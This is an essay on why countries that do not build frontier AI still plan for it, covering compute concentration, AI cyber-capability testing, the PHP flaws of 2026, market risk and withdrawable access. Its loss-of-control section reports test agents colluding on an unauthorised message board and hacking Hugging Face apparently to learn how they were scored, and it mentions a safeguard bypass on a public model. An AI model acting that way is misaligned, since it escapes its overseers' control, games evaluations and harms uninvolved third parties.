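# Why a country that does not build advanced AI may still plan for it

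## What it means to plan for AI that others build

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build these systems, and most governments never will. Many of those governments are preparing for frontier AI anyway. They fund institutes that test foreign models, commission studies of how the technology could affect their security and labour markets, and sign appeals about how companies should develop it.

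A country could reasonably leave the building of advanced AI to the United States and China and buy what works, but it would still need to plan. Most countries have never made an airliner, yet those that bought or leased jets still had to lengthen their runways and train crash investigators. AI also differs from an airliner in two ways that matter for planning: its harms can reach a country that never bought it, and the seller's government may forbid the sale. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a 2026 study by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes governments that fear missing the benefits of advanced AI while still bearing the brunt of its harms.

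Planning here means choosing, funding and rehearsing measures for the effects of advanced AI before those effects arrive. A government can do all of that without training a model.

### States outside the frontier

A non-frontier state has no developer building frontier AI and a government that does not intend to build it alone. That covers most of the world. "Middle power" is a narrower term for an advanced or regionally important economy other than the United States and China. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, suggests the G20 minus those two as a rough proxy and puts Britain first among the rest. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Race Worth Winning*, which Leicht co-wrote, defines middle powers by capability, as nations with strong institutions and industry that cannot develop frontier AI and so do not control whether or how anyone builds it.

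Most writers on the subject have middle powers in mind, which skews their advice, because most non-frontier states are smaller or poorer. Advice to exploit a place in the chip supply chain, for example, does not help a government that has none. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), another essay by Leicht, argues that middle powers have some room for manoeuvre and low-income countries have very little.

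Some countries are hard to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so part of the work on frontier AI happens in Britain, and by a strict reading Britain is a frontier state. But DeepMind belongs to an American company, and hosting a laboratory does not by itself give a country control over what the laboratory makes or who may use it. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) treats Britain as a middle power, which seems right, because Britain has more expertise and probably more influence than its peers but much the same exposure.

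France and Canada have model companies, Mistral and Cohere, that trail the frontier. RAND's *Is Europe Ready for the Rise of AGI?* puts the lag of European models at 6 to 12 months. How much this matters depends on what Winter-Levy and his colleagues call the frontier premium, the practical gap between the best systems and cheap or freely available alternatives. A French hospital loses little by using last year's model if the premium is small, but a large premium could leave a French bank defending itself with weaker tools than its attackers have. A country with its own model company can also still depend on foreign firms. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points to Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

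South Korea is the hardest country to classify. Its government pays domestic consortia to compete at building models, and they do well for the money spent, but Brookings judges that their models do not match the best American and Chinese systems.

### How concentrated frontier AI is

Computing power is the clearest case. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates from customs and production records that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. According to RAND, Europe hosts about 5% of the world total.

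An American company can own a data centre in Ireland, so the location of computing power does not show who owns it. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

Notable AI models also come mostly from a few countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France and Canada. Epoch AI curates the underlying list by hand and keeps adding to it. A later tally from South Korea's science ministry, reported by Brookings, gives the United States 59, China 35 and South Korea 8. A notable model need not be a frontier model, so both counts probably overstate how widely frontier development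 is spread.

The evidence on researchers is thinner. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, an opinion article, places nearly 70% of top-tier AI researchers in the two countries, a figure best treated as approximate. Stanford HAI agrees that the United States has more AI talent than any other country, but finds that the number of researchers and developers moving there has fallen 89% since 2017. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI talent relative to population. Researchers can move, unlike data centres, so this looks like the least secure of all these advantages.

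Private AI investment in the United States was about $286 billion in 2025, compared with a reported $12.4 billion in China, though Brookings cautions that the Chinese figure leaves out much state-directed funding. Brookings also expects the same five American companies to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. In July 2026, the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven large AI computing centres, backed by up to €10 billion of public money.

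### The Dutch case for staying out of the race

Some people in non-frontier states have looked at numbers like these and concluded that their country should not try to compete. *AI Deep Dive* (2025), a study by the Dutch national investment institution Invest-NL and the country's regional development companies, says that the Netherlands cannot compete with the United States and China on ever larger language models, does not need to, and should not want to.

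The figures above show that the Netherlands cannot compete on large models. The claim that it need not is much harder to establish. It rests on a forecast by Stefan Leijnen, who wrote the study, that the next generation of AI will learn through sensors, robots and contact with the physical world, and will have to run on little energy. Dutch firms and institutes are strong in those fields. If the forecast is wrong, the Netherlands may come to regret that it cannot compete on large models.

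Staying out of the race to build advanced AI also costs money. According to *The Netherlands must focus on next-gen and energy-efficient AI* (2025), an account of the study by the regional development agency BOM, Leijnen wants investments of €20–30 million in individual AI start-ups and more than €100 million for hardware and foundation models.

The study is advice that the Dutch government has not adopted. Other Dutch experts think it is too modest. DutchNews' *Experts call for billion-euro AI plan to keep NL competitive* (2025) reported that more than 50 of them told the economic affairs ministry in the same month that the country faced a historic choice and needed multi-billion-euro investment every year to avoid dependence on foreign technology. Meanwhile, Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, was assessing how AI could threaten the country's national security interests.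 That work is also planning, and it makes sense however much the country invests in AI.

### The argument in five steps

The case for planning without building comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI that foreign companies build may have large effects at home.
2. The state cannot count on preventing those effects, or on others to manage them on its behalf.
3. Some measures improve the outcome if the state takes them beforehand.
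4. Some of those measures are worth what they cost.
5. So the state has reason to plan.

The word "may" keeps the opening premise modest. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, relied on little more when he explained why his country had joined an international appeal on frontier AI. He said that the risks cross borders, as reported in The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The effects need not be disasters. Leicht worries that a country could lose its automatable jobs to AI services from abroad and get little of the new technology in return.

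Premise 2 makes two claims, and a critic has to refute both. The first is that a non-frontier state has no authority over the laboratories, so it cannot simply stop an effect at its source. The second is only that a government would be unwise to rely on others to handle the problem well. They might do so, for example if the United States regulated its companies carefully and shared its best models with friendly countries. But the American order of June 2026, which briefly withdrew foreign access to two leading models, makes relying on this look less wise.

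The word "beforehand" matters in premise 3 because a government could wait and save its money if every useful measure worked just as well after the event. Many do not, since they have a long lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and having it work. The European Union announced its programme of large AI computing centres in February 2025, and Brookings does not expect the first to operate until roughly mid-2028. Winter-Levy and his colleagues cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as an early bet that paid off. It did pay off, but one famous success is weak evidence for early bets in general, because industrial plans that fail get less attention. Measures that do acceptably well across many forecasts are a better argument for acting early, and Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* offers twenty of them for Europe.

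In outline, premise 4 is a matter of arithmetic. A measure pays for itself on average when *p* × *D* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that some harmful event occurs, *D* is the damage the measure would avert if it did, and *c* is the cost of the measure. Suppose a €50 million programme to harden hospital computer systems would avert €2 billion of damage in a serious AI-assisted attack. It breaks even if the chance of such an attack over the programme's life is 2.5%. These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. The formula is also easy to abuse, because multiplying a vast loss by a guessed probability can justify almost any expense. And breaking even is not enough if the same €50 million would do more good spent on nurses. So premise 4 has to be argued measure by measure. It is easier to defend for Britain's AI Security Institute, whose funding RAND puts at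 £100 million, than for a programme costing hundreds of billions.

The argument does not require certainty about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. In *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, the Centre for Future Generations judges that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. A reader who finds this too early can lower *p* for the measures that only AGI would justify and keep it unchanged for the others. A power grid, for example, needs protection from much weaker systems too. Tawil (2026) likewise argues in *The AI Labor Debate* that the case for starting to act does not depend on knowing whether AI will hollow out jobs, reshape them slowly or create new ones.

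The case for planning also holds if a country has no influence over developers. The Netherlands builds dikes even though it does not control how much rain falls on the German and Swiss parts of the Rhine basin.

The conclusion is therefore only that a state can have reason to plan. It may have better reason to spend little on planning, or to do most of it jointly with its neighbours.

### Four aims that a plan can have

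People who agree that their country needs an AI plan often want different things from it. One aim, usually called resilience, is to be able to absorb harm from AI and recover, rather than to prevent anyone from building the system that causes it. Britain's AI minister announced measures of this kind in the autumn of 2026. According to Chatham House, the plan is to strengthen government cyber defence and consider making companies report serious AI incidents. A government can do much of this work without agreement from the United States or China.

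Securing access is different because it depends on a supplier. *Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), treats guaranteed access to frontier models as the first priority for middle powers. It sees two ways to get that access, which are to depend on one of the two leaders or to have models of one's own, and it recommends that middle powers pool their money for the second. Brookings suggests cheaper precautions, such as keeping open-weight models (ones whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) as a fallback for when the best systems are unavailable.

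A country could have access to every frontier model on the day of its release and still lose income, as money that once went to wages and company profits is spent on subscription fees paid abroad. Keeping that income is therefore a separate aim from securing access, with its own tools in tax, welfare and industrial policy. Leicht notes that middle powers cannot tax AI developers as easily as the United States can.

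The last aim is to influence how companies develop AI. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from twenty countries, and the president of the European Commission, signed the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, and asked United Nations members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The signatories included the Dutch prime minister but not the United States or China, whose companies would have to change the most.

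Trying to influence AI can conflict with keeping access to it. Leicht imagines desperate middle powers trying to slow AI down, for instance by restricting exports of the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines. That would give them some influence, but they could easily lose access as a result. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter warning that countries in Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative, cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters, which reported the draft, could not establish whether anyone would send it. Even so, a government that hopes to keep American models has to consider that joining other states in steering AI might endanger its access.

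Keeping the aims apart also makes criticism easier to judge. If Estonia will never change a decision inside OpenAI, that is a good reason not to spend much on influence, but Estonia may still need to plan for AI in its hospitals.

### Where opponents part company with the argument

People who expect AI to change economies slowly enough for ordinary policy to keep up deny premise 1, that the effects at home may be large. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence institute RUSI, makes a narrower version of this objection. It argues that falling slightly behind the frontier would do little damage, because a model near the frontier is good enough for the great majority of uses. RUSI still wants governments to plan, but for how to put AI to use.

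Those who trust the US government, the EU or AI companies to deal with the risks deny premise 2, that a state cannot count on others. Those who would wait until the course of AI is clearer deny premise 3, because they think measures chosen now will probably turn out to be the wrong ones. Those who say that existing emergency and cyber-security budgets already cover the problem, or that a poor country has more urgent needs, deny premise 4, that the extra measures are worth their cost.

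An objection from the opposite direction is that if frontier AI is decisive and American access is unreliable, a country needs its own frontier system, whatever the price. Leicht (2026) sets out this view in *The Moonshot*. Anyone who holds it accepts the first two premises in an extreme form and denies premise 3 for every measure short of building. Leicht counts himself among the critics who question the view's assumptions, since fast followers may turn out to be good enough and the United States may prove more dependable than it looks. But he thinks the evidence is moving towards the worst case, and he has estimated what building a frontier system would cost. Reed, who interviewed him, gives the figure as about $500 billion over four years, shared among a group of allied democracies.

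## Harm that reaches countries which did not build the system

A country's risk from AI depends on which systems exist and who can use them. A model trained by a company in San Francisco is as useful to a criminal in Rotterdam as one trained locally, and deciding against building advanced AI does not make a country a less attractive target.

A simple sum makes the point for deliberate attacks. For each possible attacker *i*, let *aᵢ* be the probability that the attacker gets hold of a capable system, and *tᵢ* the probability that an attacker who has one turns it on this country. Let *v* be the probability that the attack succeeds and *L* the loss if it does. The expected loss is then

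Σ *aᵢ* × *tᵢ* × *v* × *L*

and no term refers to the place where a developer built the system.

Geography does matter indirectly. The government of a developer's home country can order the developer to keep a model from certain users, which lowers *a*. That government may also hear of a dangerous new ability sooner, which gives its defenders time to lower *v*. A non-frontier state has neither advantage. Building its own system might make things worse by giving spies another laboratory to steal from, but a country that abstains still faces the risks from existing laboratories.

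Harm can also reach a country that nobody is targeting. Developers may lose control of their AI systems, competition over AI may push the leading powers towards war, and a loss of investor confidence in AI may reduce the value of savings in other countries. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### Criminals and hostile states

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, mostly because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps testing whether new models can carry them out. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic had just announced and would not release to the public. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the attack, in 3 of 10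 attempts. It also solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking tasks. No model could solve any of those tasks before April 2025.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, previously unsolved attack in 3 of 10. The institute also measures the length of hacking task, in human working time, that the best models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview then exceeded both trends. The direction is hard to dispute, but the exact rate deserves little trust because the estimate is based on few models and only six tasks of eight hours or more.

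Anthropic's lead lasted only weeks before OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about the same scores. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI regards hacking skill as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If that is right, every developer that catches up in general ability will probably catch up in hacking too, and one company's decision to hold back a model gives other countries months of extra time at most.

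The networks in those tests had no defenders, so AISI built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed. The newer model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An attack on a real bank would probably cost more. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, some standard Windows protections were off, and a badly configured router gave the models a better start than AISI intended. Still, even many times $168 could be a small expense for an attacker.

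In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht expects attackers to use stolen models, models with bypassed safeguards, and open-weight models not far behind the best. There is some evidence that safeguards can be bypassed. Scripps News' *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* reports that Anthropic believed the US government had learned of a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's public Fable model.

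The same skill helps defenders, who have the harder job of repairing what they find. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, and *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Anthropic also ran its own search of open-source software. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Most of the reported flaws were still within the usual 90 days for repairs, so the share patched should have risen since, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

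Anthropic sells the model, and the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project a "PR play". He pointed out that another company, Aisle, had reproduced the findings with older, cheaper public models, as R&D World reported. This is a good reason to give Anthropic less credit, but it should not reassure anyone running a hospital network, because it would mean that the ability was already publicly available.

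In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, jointly warned that frontier models would transform both cyber attack and defence. Their statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), says "The timeline is not years, it is months," but it contains no data and names no model. It recommends patching faster, replacing unsupported systems, limiting access and rehearsing for breaches, and the agencies admit that none of this advice is new. The statement shows that well-informed officials were alarmed. They may have had secret reasons, which outsiders cannot check.

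In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre went further and told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed old weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long and that AI now helps attackers find and exploit on a much larger scale. In the sum above, foreign developers are increasing *a*, but Britain still controls much of *v*.

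Biological misuse fits the argument from exposure even better in principle. A contagious disease can reach countries the attacker never thought about, so *t* hardly matters. The public evidence is much thinner, though, and mostly concerns knowledge. AISI found in 2024 that some models answered biology and chemistry questions as well as people with doctorates, according to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*. Making and spreading a pathogen also takes materials and laboratory skill. The case for preparing rests on the size of the possible loss, and much of the preparation, such as disease surveillance, would also be useful against natural outbreaks.

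### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language, maintained by volunteers, that runs on roughly 70% of the websites whose language outsiders can identify, according to The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell* (2026). For more than a decade it contained two flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Researchers suspected a weakness in 2024 but could not work out how to exploit it, according to a BBC correspondent quoted in ITWeb's *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*. In 2026 the security companies Wiz and Calif worked out how, with the help of AI. The Free Press Journal's *PHP Security Vulnerabilities Explained* reports that Wiz built working attacks on several applications within hours.

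The researchers had planned to publish the flaws together with a full repair. Someone leaked the details on 20 October, and the PHP team rushed out its fixes the next day. Many organisations could not install them at once, partly because they did not know everywhere they were running PHP, so they switched systems off. The Netherlands took down DigiD, the system residents use to log in to public services, and France took down its prefecture websites, according to MercoPress' *Global alert over two critical PHP flaws forces government websites offline* (2026). Finland suspended public government services. Sites also went down in Denmark, Australia and Japan, and Business Today's *What is PHP* also lists Dutch hospital websites and the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

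Reports of actual attacks conflict. On 22 October MercoPress described attempts without confirmed success. Mint's *Why a PHP bug is a business risk* quotes Amazon saying that attackers were broadly exploiting the flaws and had tried one of them on a decoy server four days before the flaws became public. Patchstack, a smaller security firm, had confirmed several incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*. These accounts are mostly consistent if "exploiting" includes failed attempts. By 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

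Dutch residents lost access to public services because American AI had helped find flaws in software that their government used but did not control. The harm crossed a border without requiring a successful attack. However, it resulted from a precaution, and a person, not an AI system, leaked the details. The flaws also predated the AI. A hostile intelligence service might have found them by itself and said nothing, so the discovery probably did the Netherlands more good than harm. The episode is better evidence that countries everywhere must now repair software at short notice than that AI-assisted attackers are already doing great damage.

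Some will find that hard. Of 2.6 million servers that reported their PHP version, about 1.5 million were running one for which the search company Censys found no fix, according to Mint. The true number may be lower, because the PHP team issued minimal repairs for three retired versions.

### Accidents and loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. This has not happened, but a smaller accident in July 2026 showed how it might begin. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share AI models.

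METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Those that joined seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

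The test harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in it. Hugging Face is an American company, so this was not a case of harm to a foreign country, but the agents might as easily have targeted a platform in Paris or Nairobi. The French or Kenyan government would then have been dealing with an accident that began in a laboratory it had no right to inspect.

The incident was not a full loss of control, because it ended and OpenAI still ran its own systems afterwards. It is also a poor basis for estimating how likely something worse is, because it was a single accident in a test designed to bring out hacking skill. But Reuters reported in December that Anthropic as well as OpenAI had disclosed cases of agents leaving their test environments and hacking other systems, which the European Commission was preparing to investigate.

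Britain first responded with a statement from Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the NCSC. He said in August that recent incidents of AI models acting without permission on the open internet were a serious reminder of the risks. He called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight, and warned that detecting such behaviour afterwards would not be enough. That seems right, but when a test runs in San Francisco, the developer has to provide that oversight.

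A true loss of control would closely fit the argument from exposure, because a system that could copy itself might run in any data centre with suitable hardware, including one in a country that had never trained a model. Whether any such system will exist is disputed, and the Hugging Face incident does not settle the question.

### War and coercion between the leading powers

A war between the United States and China would hurt countries with no part in the AI race, whatever its cause. This is a reason for those countries to plan for AI only if AI makes such a war more likely. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht describes how it might. When an important technology spreads unevenly, a government that is ahead may attack while its advantage lasts, and one that is behind may attack before the gap becomes too wide.

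A government with a passing advantage may be tempted to attack before it loses it. Leicht writes that this has often happened but gives no cases. The best example may be Germany in 1914. German generals expected Russia to complete its rearmament by about 1917, and some of them preferred to fight before then. The Netherlands stayed neutral in that war but still took in about a million Belgian refugees, and in 1917 food was so short that people in Amsterdam rioted over potatoes. A passing advantage does not always lead to an attack, however. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, although some Americans wanted it to.

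Coercion is a milder version of the same danger. *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025), Clingendael's study of Dutch national security, includes two fictional examples, written to help officials think. In one, an American president makes the European Union choose between American and Chinese technology. In the other, China uses software updates to take control of Russian factories and power grids. The real evidence of pressure concerns access to American models, which is a separate subject.

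### Falling AI shares

AI can also harm a country through its savings, even if the technology does not work. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% in a day and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). A month later it was slightly lower. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about how companies were financing AI, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the result of the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres.

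People in other countries own many of the shares in companies that depend on AI, often through their pensions. If those companies lost a quarter of their value, a hypothetical €100 billion pension fund with a tenth of its money in them would lose €2.5 billion, even if its members had never used AI. Foreign suppliers, such as ASML in the Netherlands and the memory-chip makers in South Korea, also lose business if data-centre building slows.

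The damage from a market fall depends largely on debt. When technology shares collapsed after 2000, most of the loss stayed with the people who owned them. Losses on American mortgages a few years later did far more harm abroad because banks had borrowed to hold them, and the German bank IKB needed a rescue as early as 2007. So far, the fall in autumn 2026 resembles the collapse after 2000. It shows that losses on AI cross borders, but a fall in share prices is not yet contagion, in which failing borrowers bring down their lenders.

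A government that thinks the promises made for AI are exaggerated should worry about this route more than other governments do, because the most likely trigger is AI falling short of expectations. It may not need a new plan, though. Financial supervisors already test banks against large falls in share prices, and they could add a scenario in which AI companies cannot repay their debts.

### Would non-frontier states be hit harder?

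Exposure alone makes a non-frontier state only as vulnerable as the United States. Leicht makes the stronger claim that misuse might do its earliest and most dramatic harm in middle powers. Their people are rich enough for criminals to target, and their governments pay less attention to AI, so they may put up defences too late. These countries may also have less warning time, which is the time between a clear sign that an effect is coming and its arrival.

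Wealth may plausibly attract attackers, but it does not single out middle powers. American organisations are rich too, and for years they have made up the largest share of known ransomware victims. ITWeb cites figures from the security company Check Point, which found that the PHP flaws had affected 14% of organisations in Europe and 4% in Africa. That fits the idea that attackers follow money, but within Africa the figure was 7% in Kenya and only 2% in South Africa, which is richer per person. It is also unclear what Check Point counted as "affected", and the figures may mostly reflect who runs PHP.

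Slow defence is a problem, but the speed of defence seems to differ more between organisations than between countries. Whitehouse said in 2025 that some would be able to use AI for defence while "a whole swathe of the economy" would not, The Independent reported. Olivia Shen of the University of Sydney told CNN that large companies would be better prepared and that small and medium-sized ones would be "sitting ducks", according to Scripps News. In October 2026 the Dutch and Finnish authorities acted quickly, switching services off within about a day of the leak. This was disruptive, but it followed the official advice on what to do if they could not patch.

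The strongest argument is that these countries are warned later, because this follows from how developers work. A company learns what its new model can do before anyone else, then tells whom it chooses, and perhaps its own government. Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had been repairing their software for weeks when Anthropic said in May that it would next work with the American and allied governments to add more partners. Organisations outside that group started later, and governments outside it could do little to speed things up. Public testing narrows the gap, since anyone can read AISI's results, but reading that a model can break into networks doesn't give a country permission to use it to search its own.

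The Clingendael study was done for the Dutch intelligence service and the country's authority for digital infrastructure, so it is the closest thing to an official assessment of how exposed one non-frontier state might be. Gomes and colleagues held a workshop with experts from government, think tanks and the AI sector, and used it to write three scenarios for the next three to five years. The scenarios differ in whether the Netherlands has access to the best AI and how far AI spreads through daily life. In one, freely available AI helps terrorists fly a swarm of drones into container ships at Rotterdam. In another, AI agents spread everywhere while many countries compete. In the third, only the United States and China have advanced systems, and Europe depends on them entirely.

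They then rated the effect of each story on six national security interests, such as the safety of the population and the stability of the economy. Dependence on the two great powers came out worst, rated "high" for all six. The story with the drones got "medium" for five and "low" for international order. So the study finds the Netherlands more vulnerable to losing control over its technology than to criminals having wide access to AI, which is not what one would expect from the argument from misuse.

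It would be a mistake to rely on these ratings, because the study gives no probabilities and no method that others could use to reproduce the scores. The workshop considered four futures, and the study leaves out the one most like the present. That is a sensible way to get officials to consider unfamiliar futures, but it means the study cannot show how likely serious harm is. Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that they are describing what could happen, not what will. They also leave out artificial general intelligence, so their range of futures may be too narrow in that direction. Eleven months after the study came out, the Port of Rotterdam lost only its website.

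Leicht and Clingendael therefore make it plausible that non-frontier states will suffer more than frontier states, but they offer little further support for that claim. The case for planning depends only on the weaker claim that non-frontier states will suffer too, which is better supported.

### Chernobyl and the countries downwind

Austrians voted in 1978 not to start up their only nuclear power station. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, and Austria became one of the most contaminated countries in western Europe. Norway had no nuclear power stations either. Its government raised the permitted level of radioactive caesium in reindeer meat tenfold that autumn, because the old limit would have ended much of the herding that many Sami families lived on. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from almost 10,000 farms and lifted the last restrictions in 2012.

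The Soviet government did not warn any of them. On the morning of 28 April, detectors at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, some 1,100 kilometres away, picked up radioactivity on a worker's shoes. The Swedes first looked for a leak in Sweden. Moscow did not announce the accident until that evening, when the cloud had been travelling for more than two days.

After the Chernobyl accident, governments concluded that they needed their own instruments and that countries should have to report their accidents. In the following years Britain, among others, built a national network of radiation monitors. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted in September 1986, requires a government to notify other countries at once if a radioactive release may cross a border and affect their safety. The government must say what happened, when and where, either directly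 or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Soviet Union signed the convention. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

Chernobyl is a good precedent for planning without building. Austria could not have made the reactor safer, but a country in its position could measure fallout, keep contaminated food off the market and help to write a rule about warning. Measuring fallout also strengthens such a rule, because a government is less likely to hide an accident that its neighbours can detect. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws a similar lesson from past cyber crises, that middle powers are stronger when they work together.

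Harm from AI differs from radioactive fallout in several ways. A radiation detector responds to caesium regardless of who released it, but an intrusion carried out with AI can look much like any other, and no instrument in Vienna can detect that a laboratory in California has trained a dangerous model. A stolen model doesn't weaken with distance or time as fallout does, and a thief can copy it. Attackers can also choose their targets, so one who finds Austria well defended can try Slovenia.

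AI is an easier problem than radioactive fallout in one respect, because software flaws can sometimes be fixed quickly. The PHP team released repairs within a day of the leak, but nobody could repair a contaminated hillside in Wales.

A duty to notify other countries would be harder to copy for AI. The Soviet state owned the reactor and knew that it had exploded, while an AI accident may happen inside a private company whose government hears of it late. Governments agreed on the 1986 convention in only five months, partly because everyone already knew what a nuclear accident was and how to measure a release. They have no common measure for AI, and they would have to decide whether 700 agents breaking into Hugging Face was an accident that a country must report.

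## Access that another government can withdraw

Frontier AI can harm a country that never buys it, but buying it adds another risk, because the seller or the seller's government may stop the supply. The argument that this dependence is dangerous rests on the assumption that AI will become an essential input, like oil or electricity. Whoever controls the supply of such an input can refuse to sell it, raise its price, or attach conditions, such as requiring the buyer to remove Chinese equipment from its telephone networks.

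### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how governments can use global networks against other countries. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join where everyone else already is. This makes some countries more dependent than others, whereas many people had expected countries to depend on each other about equally, so that none could break a tie without badly hurting itself. A government that has legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

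A well-known example of access that another government can withdraw is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative through which banks exchange payment messages. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, following American pressure and a European regulation.

Frontier AI fits this description closely. Most users have no copy of the model and send requests to data centres that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can cut them off at any moment. The developers are American companies, which the US government can pressure more easily than it could a cooperative in Belgium. Surveillance is also possible. Anthropic retained Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. That was a reasonable precaution, but a foreign ministry that pasted a draft treaty into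 Fable 5 would have left a copy within reach of American law.

The mechanism does not work on a model that users have already downloaded, because they can run it without going through a hub. Farrell and Newman also expected countries under such pressure to look for ways around the hub, and several governments began doing so in the summer of 2026.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic had been widening foreign access to its strongest hacking model when the US government intervened. On 2 June the company offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, on condition that they met its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India* reported that the Financial Times had named some of them, including the South Korean companies Samsung,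 SK Hynix and SK Telecom, as well as NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and Swift. A day later South Korea's science ministry confirmed that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) had joined, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*.

SK Telecom was the first to lose access. The White House ordered Anthropic to revoke it over the company's alleged ties to China, according to a Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews republished. SK Telecom denies the ties. It employed seven people in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, but its parent group has large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy.

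On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5, which had more safeguards, for the public. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, then told the White House that its researchers had got round a safeguard by asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted.

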